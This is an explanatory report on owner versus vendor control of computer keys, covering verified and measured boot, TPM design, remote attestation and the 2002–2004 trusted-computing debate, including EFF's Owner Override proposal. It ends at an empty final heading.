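# Owner control and vendor control of a computer's keys, from trusted computing to governed AI accelerators

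## What it means to hold the keys to a computer

A modern computer checks digital signatures to decide which software to start, and many computers can also send an outsider signed proof of the software they have started. Both functions depend on cryptographic keys, so whoever controls the keys controls much of what the machine does. That could be the owner, meaning the person or organization that bought the computer and lawfully possesses it, or the vendor, meaning the company that makes the chip, the machine or its platform software and usually signs the lowest layer of code. A government or other outside body may also want a machine to report on its owner or restrict what the owner does with it. This report calls such a body a governing party. Since about 2000, engineers, companies, civil-liberties groups and governments have argued over who should hold the keys, first for personal computers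 and more recently for the accelerator chips that train and run AI models.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function takes a file of any size, even a whole operating system, and computes a short string of fixed length from it. Changing a single character of the file gives a quite different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that produces the same string. The hash therefore works as a fingerprint of the file. In an early analysis of the techniques described below, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, wrote that a hash lets people tell programs apart or notice a change in their code "without conveying any sort of value judgment" (EFF 2003).

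A digital signature ties the fingerprint to a signer, who has two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the procedure for federal agencies. The signer hashes the file, then feeds the hash and the secret key into an algorithm that produces the signature. Anyone who has the file, the signature and the public key can hash the file again and test whether the three match. A match shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly this file, but the file may still contain bugs, and approving it may have been a mistake. If a thief has the secret key, a match no longer shows that the signer approved the file.

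In the usual arrangement, described in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026), the software provider keeps the signing key secret and every device stores the public key. "Holding the keys" can therefore mean possessing a secret key or choosing which public keys the machine accepts. An owner can generate a key pair in a second, but the machine won't start software signed with it until someone adds the public key to the machine's list of accepted keys, a step called key enrollment. So the right to edit that list matters at least as much as possessing a secret key.

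### One start-up, from power-on to operating system

When a person turns on a computer, the first code to run is firmware, which NIST describes as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in place when the power goes off. The firmware finds and starts a boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system. If each program starts the next without checking it, a malicious boot loader can give false information to everything that starts after it.

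Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, gave an early working answer, a modified PC start-up called AEGIS. Each layer hashes the layer above it and compares the result with a stored signature before giving up control. They wrote the idea as a recurrence:

I₀ = True, and Iₙ₊₁ = Iₙ ∧ V(Lₙ₊₁)

Here Iₙ is true if layer n is intact, Lₙ₊₁ is the next layer up, V is the check of hash against signature, and ∧ means "and". A layer counts as intact only if its own check succeeds and every layer below it is intact. A real PC needs a slightly more complicated formula because its expansion cards carry their own code. Arbaugh and colleagues estimated that the checks would add only about 0.17 seconds to start-up, even on a 90 MHz Pentium.

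No check establishes I₀ = True. Arbaugh and colleagues instead assume explicitly that the attacker cannot or will not replace the motherboard or the chip that holds the first code. That first component is the root of trust, which NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Everyone else who uses the machine depends on whoever writes the bottom layer and picks the public keys inside it.

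Arbaugh and colleagues also noted that AEGIS could hold a machine to a fixed configuration, since a new operating system or a newly added expansion card would fail the check. They offered this as a further use of the design, and it surely is useful to the administrator of a network switch. But the same check is an obstacle for someone who wants to put a different operating system on a home computer.

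Arbaugh and colleagues considered three responses to a failed check: warning the user and carrying on, refusing to run the component, or fetching a good copy from a trusted source. They preferred fetching a good copy, since a warning lets corrupt code run and a refusal can leave an important machine out of service. Start-up that refuses unapproved software is called verified boot. In the version that D'Onghia and Lioy describe, a single failed signature check halts start-up, though Windows PCs first try a backup copy of the Windows boot manager.

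In measured boot, each component still hashes the next one before starting it, but it then stores the hash in a protected record and starts the next component whatever the hash is. On most PCs the record is kept in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that combines each new hash with a running hash so that later software cannot remove it. As Lacko and Švenda (2026) explain in *TPMSpy*, measured boot does not stop malicious firmware from taking control, but a correct implementation stops the firmware from erasing the evidence.

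That condition is hard to meet in practice. Lacko and Švenda ran Linux systems in virtual machines and intercepted every message between them and an emulated TPM, covering versions of systemd (the program that starts and manages services on many Linux systems) from 2020 to 2025. They found undocumented changes in what the systems recorded, and the systems measured some services inconsistently from one boot to the next. An outsider cannot rely on the record from an affected system, even if nobody has attacked it.

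### Proving the record to an outsider

A bank or an employer at the other end of a network cannot rely on a record kept inside a machine, because malicious software could send a false one. Remote attestation deals with this by having a hardware key sign the record. The outsider first sends a random number, which D'Onghia and Lioy explain guards against the reuse of an old report from before an attack. The security chip signs the recorded hashes together with that number, and the machine sends back the signed report and a log of what it started. The outsider then checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip from a known manufacturer, that the log lists known software, and that replaying the log gives the hashes in the signed report.

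*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides remote attestation among three roles. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which produces technical standards for the internet. An attester reports on itself, a verifier judges the report against a policy, and a relying party acts on the judgment. One organization can be both verifier and relying party. The division is useful because it shows that the hardware only reports fingerprints, and somebody else has to judge which ones are acceptable.

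The key that signs the report is in a chip in the owner's computer, but the owner does not fully control the key. The owner may be free to switch the chip off or withhold a report, but cannot make the chip sign a report that differs from the record. If the owner could, the outsider would learn nothing from the report.

### Four powers on one laptop

These kinds of keys confer four separate powers. The first is to decide what runs, by accepting or refusing software at start-up. The second is to replace software by supplying new code that the machine will accept. A person may be able to block an update without being able to supply a substitute. The third is to learn what is running, through attestation. The fourth is to withdraw permission later, so that software that started yesterday will not start tomorrow.

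Suppose an employee buys a Lenovo ThinkPad and also uses it for work. Out of the box, Secure Boot, the form of verified boot found on PCs, lets the laptop start software signed by Microsoft or Lenovo. Microsoft's *Diving into Secure Boot* shows public keys from both companies on a Lenovo machine's list of trusted keys. The maker loads the lists of accepted and banned software at the factory and then locks them, but Microsoft's instructions to PC makers allow a physically present user to change them through the firmware's menus. According to the conference slide *Key Management*, users can edit the list of trusted keys on most machines. They can usually turn Secure Boot off as well. So the employee, as owner, ultimately decides which operating system runs.

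Microsoft requires the maker to sign all the firmware, the layer beneath the operating system, and to prevent a return to older versions. On a laptop that enforces these rules, only the holder of the maker's signing key can produce replacement firmware that the machine will accept. The employee can replace Windows with Linux but cannot replace Lenovo's firmware with a homemade version.

Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* describes how an employer can check whether an employee-owned laptop is safe to give access to company files. The laptop sends its start-up log and signed record to a cloud service that Microsoft runs. The service checks them and reports to the employer's device-management system, which can make the company's login system refuse access. The feature is off until management or antivirus software turns it on, and a bad result does not stop the laptop from starting.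 The employer can learn about the laptop's condition this way but cannot control what it runs at home.

Microsoft holds most of the power to withdraw approval from boot software. It requires PC makers to include one of its keys so that it can add entries to the accepted and banned lists after the sale. An entry on the banned list overrides one on the accepted list. Microsoft has used this power on its own products. *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* covers the banning of Windows boot managers in response to a security flaw.

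These powers affect one another. An employee can escape a ban by switching Secure Boot off, but the attestation service checks whether Secure Boot was on, and the employer may respond by cutting off e-mail. The employee still has the power to decide what runs, but someone else's power to learn about that decision can lead to a penalty for using it.

One party can also hold all four powers. Microsoft describes itself as the platform owner of the servers in Azure, its cloud-computing business. The servers leave the factory with Secure Boot on, and Microsoft's own tools guard against anyone turning it off, whether by accident or maliciously. The hashes, signatures and lists are the same as on the ThinkPad, but they cause no conflict between owner and vendor because the owner sets the policy.

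### Protection for the owner or against the owner

The whole argument over keys involves the question of whether a computer protects its owner or defends against them. Every security design starts from a threat model, a statement of which attackers it should stop. For a long time designers assumed that the owner was the one to protect. Verified boot and attestation make it practical to defend against the owner instead, and EFF objected that the owner then becomes "just another attacker".

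There are respectable reasons for the second answer. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that installs a machine-learning model in the devices it sells and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". A hospital may want to withhold health records from a computer in an unknown state, regardless of what its user wants. Someone renting a cloud server is in a similar position. *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* points out that people using someone else's machine have to trust its owner to measure it correctly and to build something worth trusting. If the owner could not falsify the machine's report, the renter would not need to trust the owner as much.

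Part of the difficulty is technical, because a computer cannot directly tell an owner who changes the software on purpose from a virus that changes it with the owner's privileges. The common workaround is to require a person to be physically present, for example to press a key during start-up, which a virus cannot do. This still does not distinguish the owner from a thief or a dishonest repairer, and it is inconvenient for anyone who runs many servers remotely.

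Under a test EFF proposed, attestation helps the owner when the party receiving the report wants what the owner wants, and can harm the owner otherwise. Its example was online banking. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another one set it to identify itself as Microsoft's. Routine attestation would defeat that workaround. The same kind of signed report would let a bank detect changes made by a virus, which the customer would welcome, and lock out a customer who had deliberately chosen a different browser.

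## Palladium, the TPM and "treacherous computing", 1999 to 2003

EFF published its analysis during a dispute over two projects that many people, including some experts, mistook for one. A consortium of computer companies was specifying a security chip, the TPM. Microsoft was designing a protected compartment for Windows, which needed a security chip and a good deal of other new hardware. The projects were easy to confuse because Microsoft also belonged to the consortium and both projects changed their names in early 2003. But the confusion led critics to blame the chip for things that only other software could do, which let its defenders answer them without addressing the stronger objections.

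### Two projects and their names

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard (HP), IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) on 11 October 1999. Metzger (1999), in *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join*, forwarded the announcement to a cryptography mailing list. The announcement is mostly about commerce. The founders cited a forecast that online trade between businesses would reach $1.3 trillion by 2003, and argued that companies with networked PCs lacked a standard set of hardware security functions. They also promised that an owner could "maintain complete control over information contained by the system".

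The alliance released a first public draft in August 2000 and version 1.1b, the text at the center of the dispute, in February 2002. By then IBM was already selling laptops and desktops with an earlier security chip of its own. The alliance had more than 180 members by October 2002, according to *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance*, a talk by Pato (2002), a researcher at HP's laboratories.

Palladium began separately, in 1997, when Peter Biddle, Microsoft's contact with the makers of DVD drives, and two company researchers started looking for a way to calm Hollywood's fear of digital copying. Microsoft made the project public in late June 2002, by then as a security measure for companies and consumers. A product manager insisted that it "was not born out of the TCPA work", according to eWeek's *Microsofts Latest Security Plan*. PC and processor makers rejected Microsoft's suggestion that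 they had needed prodding to act, eWeek's *Palladium Talk Riles OEMs* (2002) reported.

In January 2003 Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). In April a group of companies including Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and the chipmaker AMD launched the Trusted Computing Group. Fisher (2003) reported in *Trusted Computing Group Forms* that the new group planned to adopt the alliance's specifications and invited all of the alliance's roughly 200 members to join.

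### The four features of Palladium

Windows lets outside companies add drivers and other components that run with the full powers of the operating system, so a single malicious component can read everything. In *An Overview of Palladium*, a talk at MIT in October 2002, the Microsoft architect LaMacchia asked how a PC could keep secrets under those conditions without losing the openness that made PCs useful. Microsoft proposed to leave Windows alone and build a small second system beside it.

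The processor would gain a new "trusted" mode, and the machine could mark parts of its memory as trusted. Only code running in trusted mode could read or change that memory, a protection called memory curtaining. A small kernel called the nexus would run in this mode and manage protected programs, which Microsoft called agents. Even a virus with full control of Windows could not read the agents' memory.

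Curtained memory doesn't stop a virus from recording a password as the user types it, or from drawing a fake window that looks like a protected program. For secure input and output, the keyboard and mouse would connect through a special hub that exchanged protected messages with the nexus, and the nexus would send the picture to the graphics processor over an encrypted link.

Sealed storage is encryption that a machine will undo only while it is running specified software. When the nexus started, the security chip would compute the nexus's hash and store it in a register that software could not overwrite. A program could then ask the chip to seal a secret to a particular hash. The chip would return an encrypted package, which it would decrypt only if the running nexus had that hash. The nexus would offer the same service to its agents. In *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 EFF analysis, Schoen gives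 the example of a private diary. The SirCam worm had e-mailed people's files to strangers. If a stranger received a sealed diary, they could not read it, and neither could a tampered copy of the diary program on the original machine.

The fourth feature was remote attestation, in which the chip would sign the hash of the nexus for a distant server. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published, the company's Bryan Willman compared this to having a document notarized, since a notary confirms who signed a document without judging whether it is any good. LaMacchia's slides distinguish attestation, which would let a distant party believe facts about somebody else's computer, from the other features, which were needed to protect against malicious code. Most of the controversy was about attestation.

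Microsoft promised that users would choose which nexus to run and which applications to run on it, that existing software would go on working, and that outsiders would be able to review its own nexus code. In a technical FAQ of July 2003, Microsoft (2003) added that the design offered no defense against hardware attacks by a person in control of the machine. It also acknowledged that patents covered much of the architecture and that it had not settled licensing terms, so nobody yet knew what conditions would apply to the promise that "anyone can write a nexus". Microsoft never shipped the design in this form, so these statements describe only intentions.

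### How the TPM keeps its records

The TPM has counterparts only to Palladium's sealed storage and attestation. It does not control memory, the keyboard or the screen. The *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) Main Specification Version 1.1b* (2002), which the Trusted Computing Group inherited from the alliance, describes the TPM's design.

The chip contains a set of platform configuration registers, each 160 bits long, which return to a known value whenever the machine powers up. Software cannot write a value into a register. It can only "extend" the register with a new measurement, usually the hash of the next program to start:

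new value = SHA-1(old value ‖ measurement)

Version 1.1b prescribes SHA-1 as the hash function, and ‖ means that the chip joins the two values end to end. In a toy version that shows the effect with two-digit numbers, the "hash" is the last two digits of seven times the old value plus the measurement.

| Component started | Measurement | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (power on) | | | 00 |
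| Firmware | 41 | 7 × 0 + 41 = 41 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 23 | 7 × 41 + 23 = 310 | 10 |
| Operating system | 58 | 7 × 10 + 58 = 128 | 28 |

If someone has altered the boot loader so that it measures 24, the register goes to 11 and ends at 35, even though the operating system is genuine. The order of measurement also matters, since measuring the original boot loader before the firmware would give a final value of 72. In this toy version, a malicious program can report a made-up measurement of 83 when the register holds 35. Since 7 × 35 + 83 = 328, the register returns to 28, the value for an unaltered boot. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement with SHA-1.

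The arrangement protects the evidence and also saves memory. The chip would need an unpredictable amount of space to store every value separately, so the detailed log stays outside it.

On a PC, the root of trust for these measurements is a block of the firmware. Under the specification, this block may run only the programs intended by "the entity that vouches for" it, and according to Pato's slides, only such authorized parties should be able to rewrite it. So on a compliant machine the vendor would decide which instructions ran first, whatever the owner did with the rest.

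### Ownership, sealing and identity

A new TPM can arrive switched off and without an owner. In the most cautious sequence, the buyer enables the chip, takes ownership of it and then activates it. Taking ownership installs a secret authorization value, and the chip treats whoever knows that value as its owner. Pato suggested thinking of the owner as the "Platform Administrator", and on an office PC that would normally be the employer. A TPM can have only one owner at a time. A reset discards its secrets and leaves it without an owner until someone takes ownership again.

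At the owner's request, the chip creates a storage root key whose private half never leaves the chip. That key encrypts other keys, which encrypt further keys and data, and the encrypted packages can sit on an ordinary disk. A sealed package also includes the register values that the machine must have before the chip will decrypt it, and the values at the time of sealing. Without the second set of values, an attacker could start a second operating system, seal a forged key for the first one to find, and substitute a matching forged list of authorized users.

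Some keys can move to another machine, but the owner cannot move non-migratable keys. The specification allows non-migratable data to be transferred only with the help of the manufacturer or its representative. A separate rule lets a third party, with the user's consent, tie its own private key to a particular TPM without revealing the key to the machine's owner or user.

For attestation, the chip needs a key that outsiders can recognize as belonging to a genuine TPM, called the endorsement key. Each TPM has its own endorsement key and belongs to one machine, so the key also identifies the machine. If it signed every report, any two websites could compare the reports they received and find that they had the same visitor. The specification therefore has the chip create separate identity keys for signing, and an outside organization, the privacy certificate authority, vouches for them.

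William Arbaugh, first author of the AEGIS paper, described the exchange in July 2002 in *The TCPA; What's wrong; What's right and what to do about*. The machine sends the authority its new public key and three credentials, which cover the TPM's endorsement key, the machine model and the TPM's conformance with the specification. The authority checks them and issues a certificate for the new key with the name left blank. An outsider can then see that a real TPM signed the report without learning which one.

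Arbaugh pointed out that the authority can link all the identities it has certified for one machine, and that if it cooperates with a company that holds product-registration records, the two can identify the person behind them. David Safford, a researcher at IBM who defended the chip, replied that a user could pick a different authority for each identity or turn the endorsement key off. Using several authorities helps, but each sees the same endorsement key, so they could still match their records. Microsoft planned a similar scheme for Palladium and conceded in its FAQ that the certifying companies "would have the technical means" to keep such a mapping. Arbaugh was right about this, and the remedy depended on finding an authority that would not abuse its position.

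### The case against

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, published the first version of *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) on 26 June, within days of Microsoft's announcement. He expanded it that summer and rewrote it in August 2003. He nicknamed the security chip "Fritz", after Senator Fritz Hollings, who wanted Congress to make such technology compulsory in consumer electronics.

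The later version, *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), gave the most weight to economics. Anderson reported that economists had found a software company to be worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch to competitors. A company with a mature product can therefore grow faster than its market only by making it more expensive to switch. His example was a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with the free OpenOffice. In 2003 the firm had to install the program, train its staff and convert its files. Five years later it might hold protected documents from a thousand clients, and would need a signed digital certificate from each client before OpenOffice could open them. Few firms would bother, so Microsoft could raise its prices.

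The same machinery could support censorship. An application on a trusted machine would take its rules from a server that the application's vendor controlled, and the rules could list files that the application must refuse to open or must delete. Anderson expected the police to be first to use this, against a child-abuse image or a sabotage manual. A libel claimant would follow, and after that "the trickle will become a flood". A court could give its order to the software company, without the cooperation of the person whose computer held the file.

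Users could switch the system off, but Anderson argued that they would then lose the keys to their own files and perhaps to their bank accounts, so "you may have more freedom, but end up having less choice". At a Trusted Computing Group symposium in Berlin in July 2003, he applied the argument to foreign policy. He imagined a President Clinton in 2010 with two red buttons on her desk, one to launch missiles at China and the other to turn off every PC there, and asked which one the Chinese would fear more. A heckler called out, "What about the button that turns off the PCs in Europe?" Anderson conceded that his remark might be an exaggeration, though "only a slight one". The heckler's question extended the point to the supplier's allies, since anyone who depends on a foreign supplier's keys is exposed.

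Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, asked in 2002, "Who should your computer take its orders from?" He argued that the technology should be called "treacherous computing" because the machine would hold keys hidden from its owner and use them to enforce other people's rules. *Can You Trust Your Computer?* describes an employee whose boss e-mails an order to shred audit documents. In 2002 the employee could forward that e-mail to a reporter, but if it were protected, the reporter's computer would not open it, and the message might also erase itself.

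Stallman granted that supporters were often right about the benefits, but he thought the benefits unimportant. He explained why using GNU Privacy Guard, his own movement's encryption program. Someone who decrypts a message with it gets an ordinary document that they can copy, forward or encrypt again. A treacherous-computing program would show the text on the screen without giving the user that document.

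Stallman also warned that "some versions" of treacherous computing might make free operating systems impossible to install, but neither of the designs then proposed was such a version. Schoen, himself a critic, wrote that nothing in either project inherently stopped people from using any operating system or program. Stallman later revised his view of the TPM twice. In 2015 he judged the chips harmless because they had failed as a basis for attestation to film and music companies. In 2022 he wrote that the second-generation TPM had made his old warning "terrifyingly real".

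### Safford's rebuttal

Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM*, defended only the TCPA chip. He left Palladium and digital rights management (DRM), the use of technical controls to limit copying of music and films, for others to defend. He called DRM "stupid" because, he said, it could never be effective. He was speaking for himself rather than for IBM, and had checked his statements on a machine with a TCPA chip, running both Windows and Linux.

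In *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2002) wrote that the chip, which he called Fritz, would "take charge" when a PC starts, checking and executing each component in turn. Safford replied that the chip executes nothing and only answers requests. The specification supports Safford: the firmware measures each component, reports the result to the TPM and passes control onward, and the designers describe the TPM's role in storage as that of a "slave device". By 2003 Anderson was calling the chip passive, but he presented this as a change from an "initial version" that had supervised start-up. However, the chip was already passive in version 1.1b of the specification, which predates the first FAQ by four months.

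Safford was also right that the chip had no list of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers. Anderson had relied on those lists in claiming that the chip would check for pirated operating systems even with its trusted functions switched off, so that Washington could shut down Saddam Hussein's PCs in a war by blacklisting his Windows licenses. The closest feature in the specification is a set of expected measurements that an outsider can compare with a machine's report, and a mismatch does not stop the machine. In 2003 Anderson dropped the Saddam example and attributed the checks to the nexus instead. Microsoft denied that as well, stating in its FAQ that the nexus takes no part in starting Windows and cannot block a program that doesn't use it.

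Without those lists, the second red button could not turn off a PC. A foreign vendor could stop supplying the keys and rules that its applications depend on, but the machines would still start as usual, with many of their documents unreadable. That threat is weaker than Anderson's image suggests, and it exists only where people rely on the protected applications. His 2003 argument that switching the system off would become more costly also rested on this reliance.

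Arbaugh had written that the chip's protections depended on trusted root certificates. Safford answered that none of its functions required one, except proving to a third party that a machine has an approved chip. He was right about storage and ordinary signing, since the chip makes its own storage root key and can seal data without anyone's approval. But the exception he named, attestation, was the function the critics feared most.

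Safford also said that IBM had never recorded any endorsement keys, because no customer had asked for it. This claim is about one company's practice, so it can't be checked against the specification. Without a record of which endorsement keys belong to genuine chips, nobody can certify an identity key, and Safford said that IBM's chips did not support such certification. The IBM machines people could buy in 2002 therefore did not offer working attestation to strangers. Anderson and Arbaugh, however, were objecting to what the design permitted, and a manufacturer could start recording keys at any time.

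The hardest claim to judge is Safford's statement that the TPM's designers meant it to protect users' data from outsiders, not from the machine's owner. He pointed out that the evaluation target for the chip left out hardware tamper resistance, and that IBM mounted its version on a small removable board. He seems to be right about physical attack, since the specification sets no level of physical protection and leaves that to a separate document. Anderson had said that an early version would be vulnerable to someone who read unencrypted data on the connection between the chip and the processor. Safford replied that private keys never leave the chip unencrypted. This is true but does not answer Anderson's objection, because when the chip successfully unseals a secret, it sends it out as plain text.

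The specification is much stricter about software attacks. The platform has to resist every method that works by running instructions on the machine, including the owner's instructions. The owner cannot extract a non-migratable key, make a register show a false history, or read a third party's key after consenting to hold it. The chip was therefore built to resist its owner in these respects, and the owner could get around them only by physically tampering with the hardware. Safford inferred that a chip open to physical attack was unsuitable for DRM. That may be so for a film studio, since one skilled attacker can copy a film for everybody. But Anderson's law firm would stay locked in even with a weak chip, because law firms don't take their computers apart to read their clients' documents.

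Safford compared blaming the chip for DRM with governments' attempts to ban encryption because terrorists use it. The comparison works for functions in which the user holds the key, but Stallman's contrast with GNU Privacy Guard is a better guide where someone else controls access to the contents. Microsoft's FAQ states that NGSCB "is not DRM" but makes "DRM-style policy enforcement" possible. It defines DRM as enforcing accepted rules even if the machine's owner later tries to subvert them. By Microsoft's own account, then, an owner who has accepted the rules cannot later withdraw consent on that machine.

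Safford also objected to Anderson's treating the chip and Palladium as one system. In 2002 Anderson wrote that Palladium would build on TCPA hardware, which was roughly right about the plan but wrong about the existing chips. Microsoft stated the following year that the version 1.1 chips then on sale would not work with NGSCB, and that it expected the next version, 1.2, to work.

The last dispute concerned free software. Anderson had argued that trusted computing would undermine the General Public License, which lets anyone modify a program so long as they share the source code of any modified copies they distribute. He said a modified Linux would need an expensive evaluation and a certificate specific to each user's chip. Safford called this "pure invention" and reported that he and his colleagues were preparing to release TCPA code for Linux under that license. Schoen notes that IBM researchers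 did so. The specification's account of measurement and storage does not require a certificate for code, so Anderson had the mechanism wrong. But Pato's slides show that the recipient of an attestation would rely on signed certificates stating, for example, that a certain hash belongs to a certain version of the firmware. A programmer who changes one line of Linux gets a new hash that no certificate covers. The modified system would still run, but a bank or film studio could refuse to deal with it.

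### Arbaugh's five suggestions

Three months before Safford's paper, Arbaugh had proposed changes meant to keep the technology's good uses and remove the bad ones. He asked the alliance to let owners load their own trusted root certificates and disable the TPM completely, to provide complete privacy, to work with open-source programmers and to hold a technical workshop. Safford thought these were the most reasonable of the criticisms he was answering. He accepted the last two requests without argument and said that code for Linux was on its way.

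The request for a complete off switch was based on a correct reading of the specification, under which a disabled TPM still records measurements. The designers justified this as keeping the records up to date. Arbaugh feared that the recording, together with a fixed root for storage, would stop people from running the operating system of their choice, but it would not, because extending a register blocks nothing. Safford replied that the owner of an IBM machine could unplug the board, but this was a feature of IBM's product, and the specification gave owners of other brands no such right.

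Arbaugh's first suggestion was to let owners load their own root certificates, which he expected would allow them to use any operating system and applications they liked. Safford replied that this made no sense for the chip, which neither contains nor loads any certificates. He added that the owner could load or delete every key except the endorsement key. This overstated the owner's control, because the owner cannot load a non-migratable key from outside. Safford was right on the main point, because Arbaugh had mistaken the storage root for something an outside authority controlled. Replacing the endorsement key would indeed be pointless, since no outsider would recognize the new one.

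Arbaugh's idea was sound for computers that refuse to start unsigned software. On those machines, the right to add one's own root certificate, which amounts to key enrollment, decides whether the owner can install another operating system. The TPM of 2002 did not block any software, so it had no list of approved keys for the owner to edit. In attestation, the bank or film studio at the other end keeps the list of acceptable keys and hashes, and the owner cannot alter it by changing their own machine. Arbaugh partly acknowledged this when he warned that an owner who loaded a different root might lose access to protected content. Schoen instead proposed giving owners control over what the machine reports.

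## The Owner Override proposal, 2002 to 2004

Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, sketched Owner Override in October 2002, after EFF had met people from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance and from Intel, which was developing LaGrande, a set of hardware protections for PCs similar to the ones Palladium needed. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002), by one of the EFF participants, reports that the companies' people asked how to redesign the technology so that it would mainly help users trust their own computers. Schoen answered with Owner Override, which in that version let an owner read data that a program had put in sealed storage to keep it from them. The designs already had to distinguish a physical action by a person at the machine from an instruction sent by software, and Schoen saw no reason why the same signal could not authorize an override.

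By October 2003, when EFF published his analysis of trusted computing, Schoen had applied the override to attestation instead. The override would let the owner make the security chip sign a report of software that the machine was not running. This looks like sabotage of attestation, and some critics said so. Schoen defended the idea by first considering what outsiders could find out about an ordinary PC.

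### Why an outsider's uncertainty protects the owner

In 2003, a website could ask a visitor's browser to identify itself but could not check the answer. When MSN, Microsoft's online service, briefly refused to serve pages to rival browsers, people set those browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. The developers of Samba, a free file server, studied the protocol that Windows file servers use and wrote a substitute that Windows machines treat as a Windows server. Instant-messaging companies often tried to block competitors' programs but seldom succeeded for long. Schoen concluded that a company cannot force its customers to use the software it prefers if it cannot find out what they are using, and that its lack of this knowledge almost always benefits the customers.

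Schoen made the point more exactly at the end of the year in comments he wrote for Intel, *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), using a comparison from the economist Thomas Schelling. Under a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so nobody can usefully bribe or threaten them. A computer owner without attestation is in the same position. Nobody can punish the owner for running disapproved software, or for keeping quiet about it, because the owner has no convincing proof to withhold. Attestation creates that proof, so a site that insists on a report receives "the whole truth or a highly suspicious 'No Comment'", as Schoen put it in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* (2003).

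The comparison also shows a drawback. An owner who cannot prove anything cannot make a promise that a stranger can check, and an owner might sometimes want to make one.

### Whether refusing is a real choice

Some developers of trusted computing replied that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline to give a report. Schoen thought it economically unreasonable to assume that people benefit from a technology merely because they can choose whether to use it. In his comments to Intel, he added that people who never opt in can end up worse off than before. If most of a service's customers start attesting, the service can refuse the rest without losing much business, and users of a minority operating system lose access they previously had because of other people's choices.

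Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar who followed the dispute, took the same view of Intel's plans. In *Intel LaGrande Policy Draft* (Bechtold, 2003), he noted that he was also free not to use the telephone system, and asked whether anyone would call that a choice.

The best reply came from Unlimited Freedom, a blog that defended the technology. Its *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) argued that EFF had used the wrong baseline. EFF compared a service that demands attestation with the same service offered without it, but some services might not exist unless their providers could protect their data. A user who turns down such a service is no worse off than before. If customers hated the new terms, the blog argued, a competitor could offer better ones and win their business.

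The argument about baselines holds for new services but not for MSN or the banks, which were already serving customers whose software they could not verify. The argument about competitors holds only if a competitor can supply the same thing. In his 2004 comments to the Trusted Computing Group, Schoen quoted the writer Karen Coyle, who had pointed out, in discussing online privacy policies, that a reader who wants the *New York Times* gains nothing from being able to read another newspaper.

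Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, also points out that attestation can shut people out unintentionally. A hash doesn't show whether software is acceptable, so somebody has to study each new configuration before a service can accept it, which might cost millions of dollars. Services will study the common configurations first and may never get to the rare ones, which then become rarer. Without attestation, the developers of a minority system can make it compatible with a service themselves, as Samba's did, but with attestation their work is wasted unless the service also pays to approve the result.

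His example was Netrek, an open-source multiplayer game that long used a software check to keep out cheats. Its developers wanted outsiders to write compatible programs, but its servers admitted only approved copies, so players could not join a game with a copy they had compiled from the published source code. In January 2005, Bechtold wrote for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2005) that the argument about costs was pretty powerful and that he had found no good response to it.

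William Arbaugh, whose five suggestions to the alliance came before Schoen's, still did not accept that attestation gave outsiders control. David Wagner (2003), in *example: secure computing kernel needed*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, granted that attestation does not let a remote party operate someone's computer, but argued that it lets that party exert control in a way that was impossible before. Arbaugh replied in the same thread that strong authentication must then give the same control, since it also lets a remote party decide, based on identity, whether to deal with someone. He added that attestation could serve ordinary users, for example by letting members of a private file-sharing network keep out a copy of the program that the record industry had modified to expose them.

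The file-sharing example is a good one, because an override would let the record industry falsify what its own machines report. The parallel with authentication is weaker. A customer can prove who they are while running any software they like, but they can honestly pass a software check only by running what the other side has approved.

### How the override would work

Suppose a woman runs Linux at home and her bank accepts only machines that attest to running an unmodified copy of Windows. Normally her TPM would sign its true register values, and the bank would see that she was running Linux and refuse her.

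With Owner Override she would instead confirm her physical presence at the machine and supply the TPM owner's credentials. She would then choose the register values of a standard Windows start-up. The chip would sign those values, along with the bank's random number, as if the registers held them. Ordinary software could supply a matching log, and the bank's checks would all succeed.

The function would not change the registers, and a virus could not trigger it, since a virus cannot press a key and should not know the owner's credentials. A report of unmodified Windows would therefore mean either that the machine was running it or that the owner wanted the bank to think so. As Schoen described it, attestation would reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge, but owners could conceal changes they had made on purpose.

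Nikita Borisov proposed a variant that others called "Owner Gets Key". The TPM would give its owner the secret key that signs attestations, and the owner could then sign any report without using the TPM. Schoen thought the effect would be similar and that the variant might require fewer changes to the existing design.

Wagner (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, distinguished owner-directed attestation, which shows a computer's owner what the computer is running, from third-party-directed attestation, which shows this to somebody else. The machines the industry was designing offered the third-party kind, because the manufacturer installed a key that the owner never learned. Wagner argued that all the feared harms, such as DRM and lock-in, came from this arrangement, and that an override in effect converts it into owner-directed attestation.

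### Ten thousand PCs

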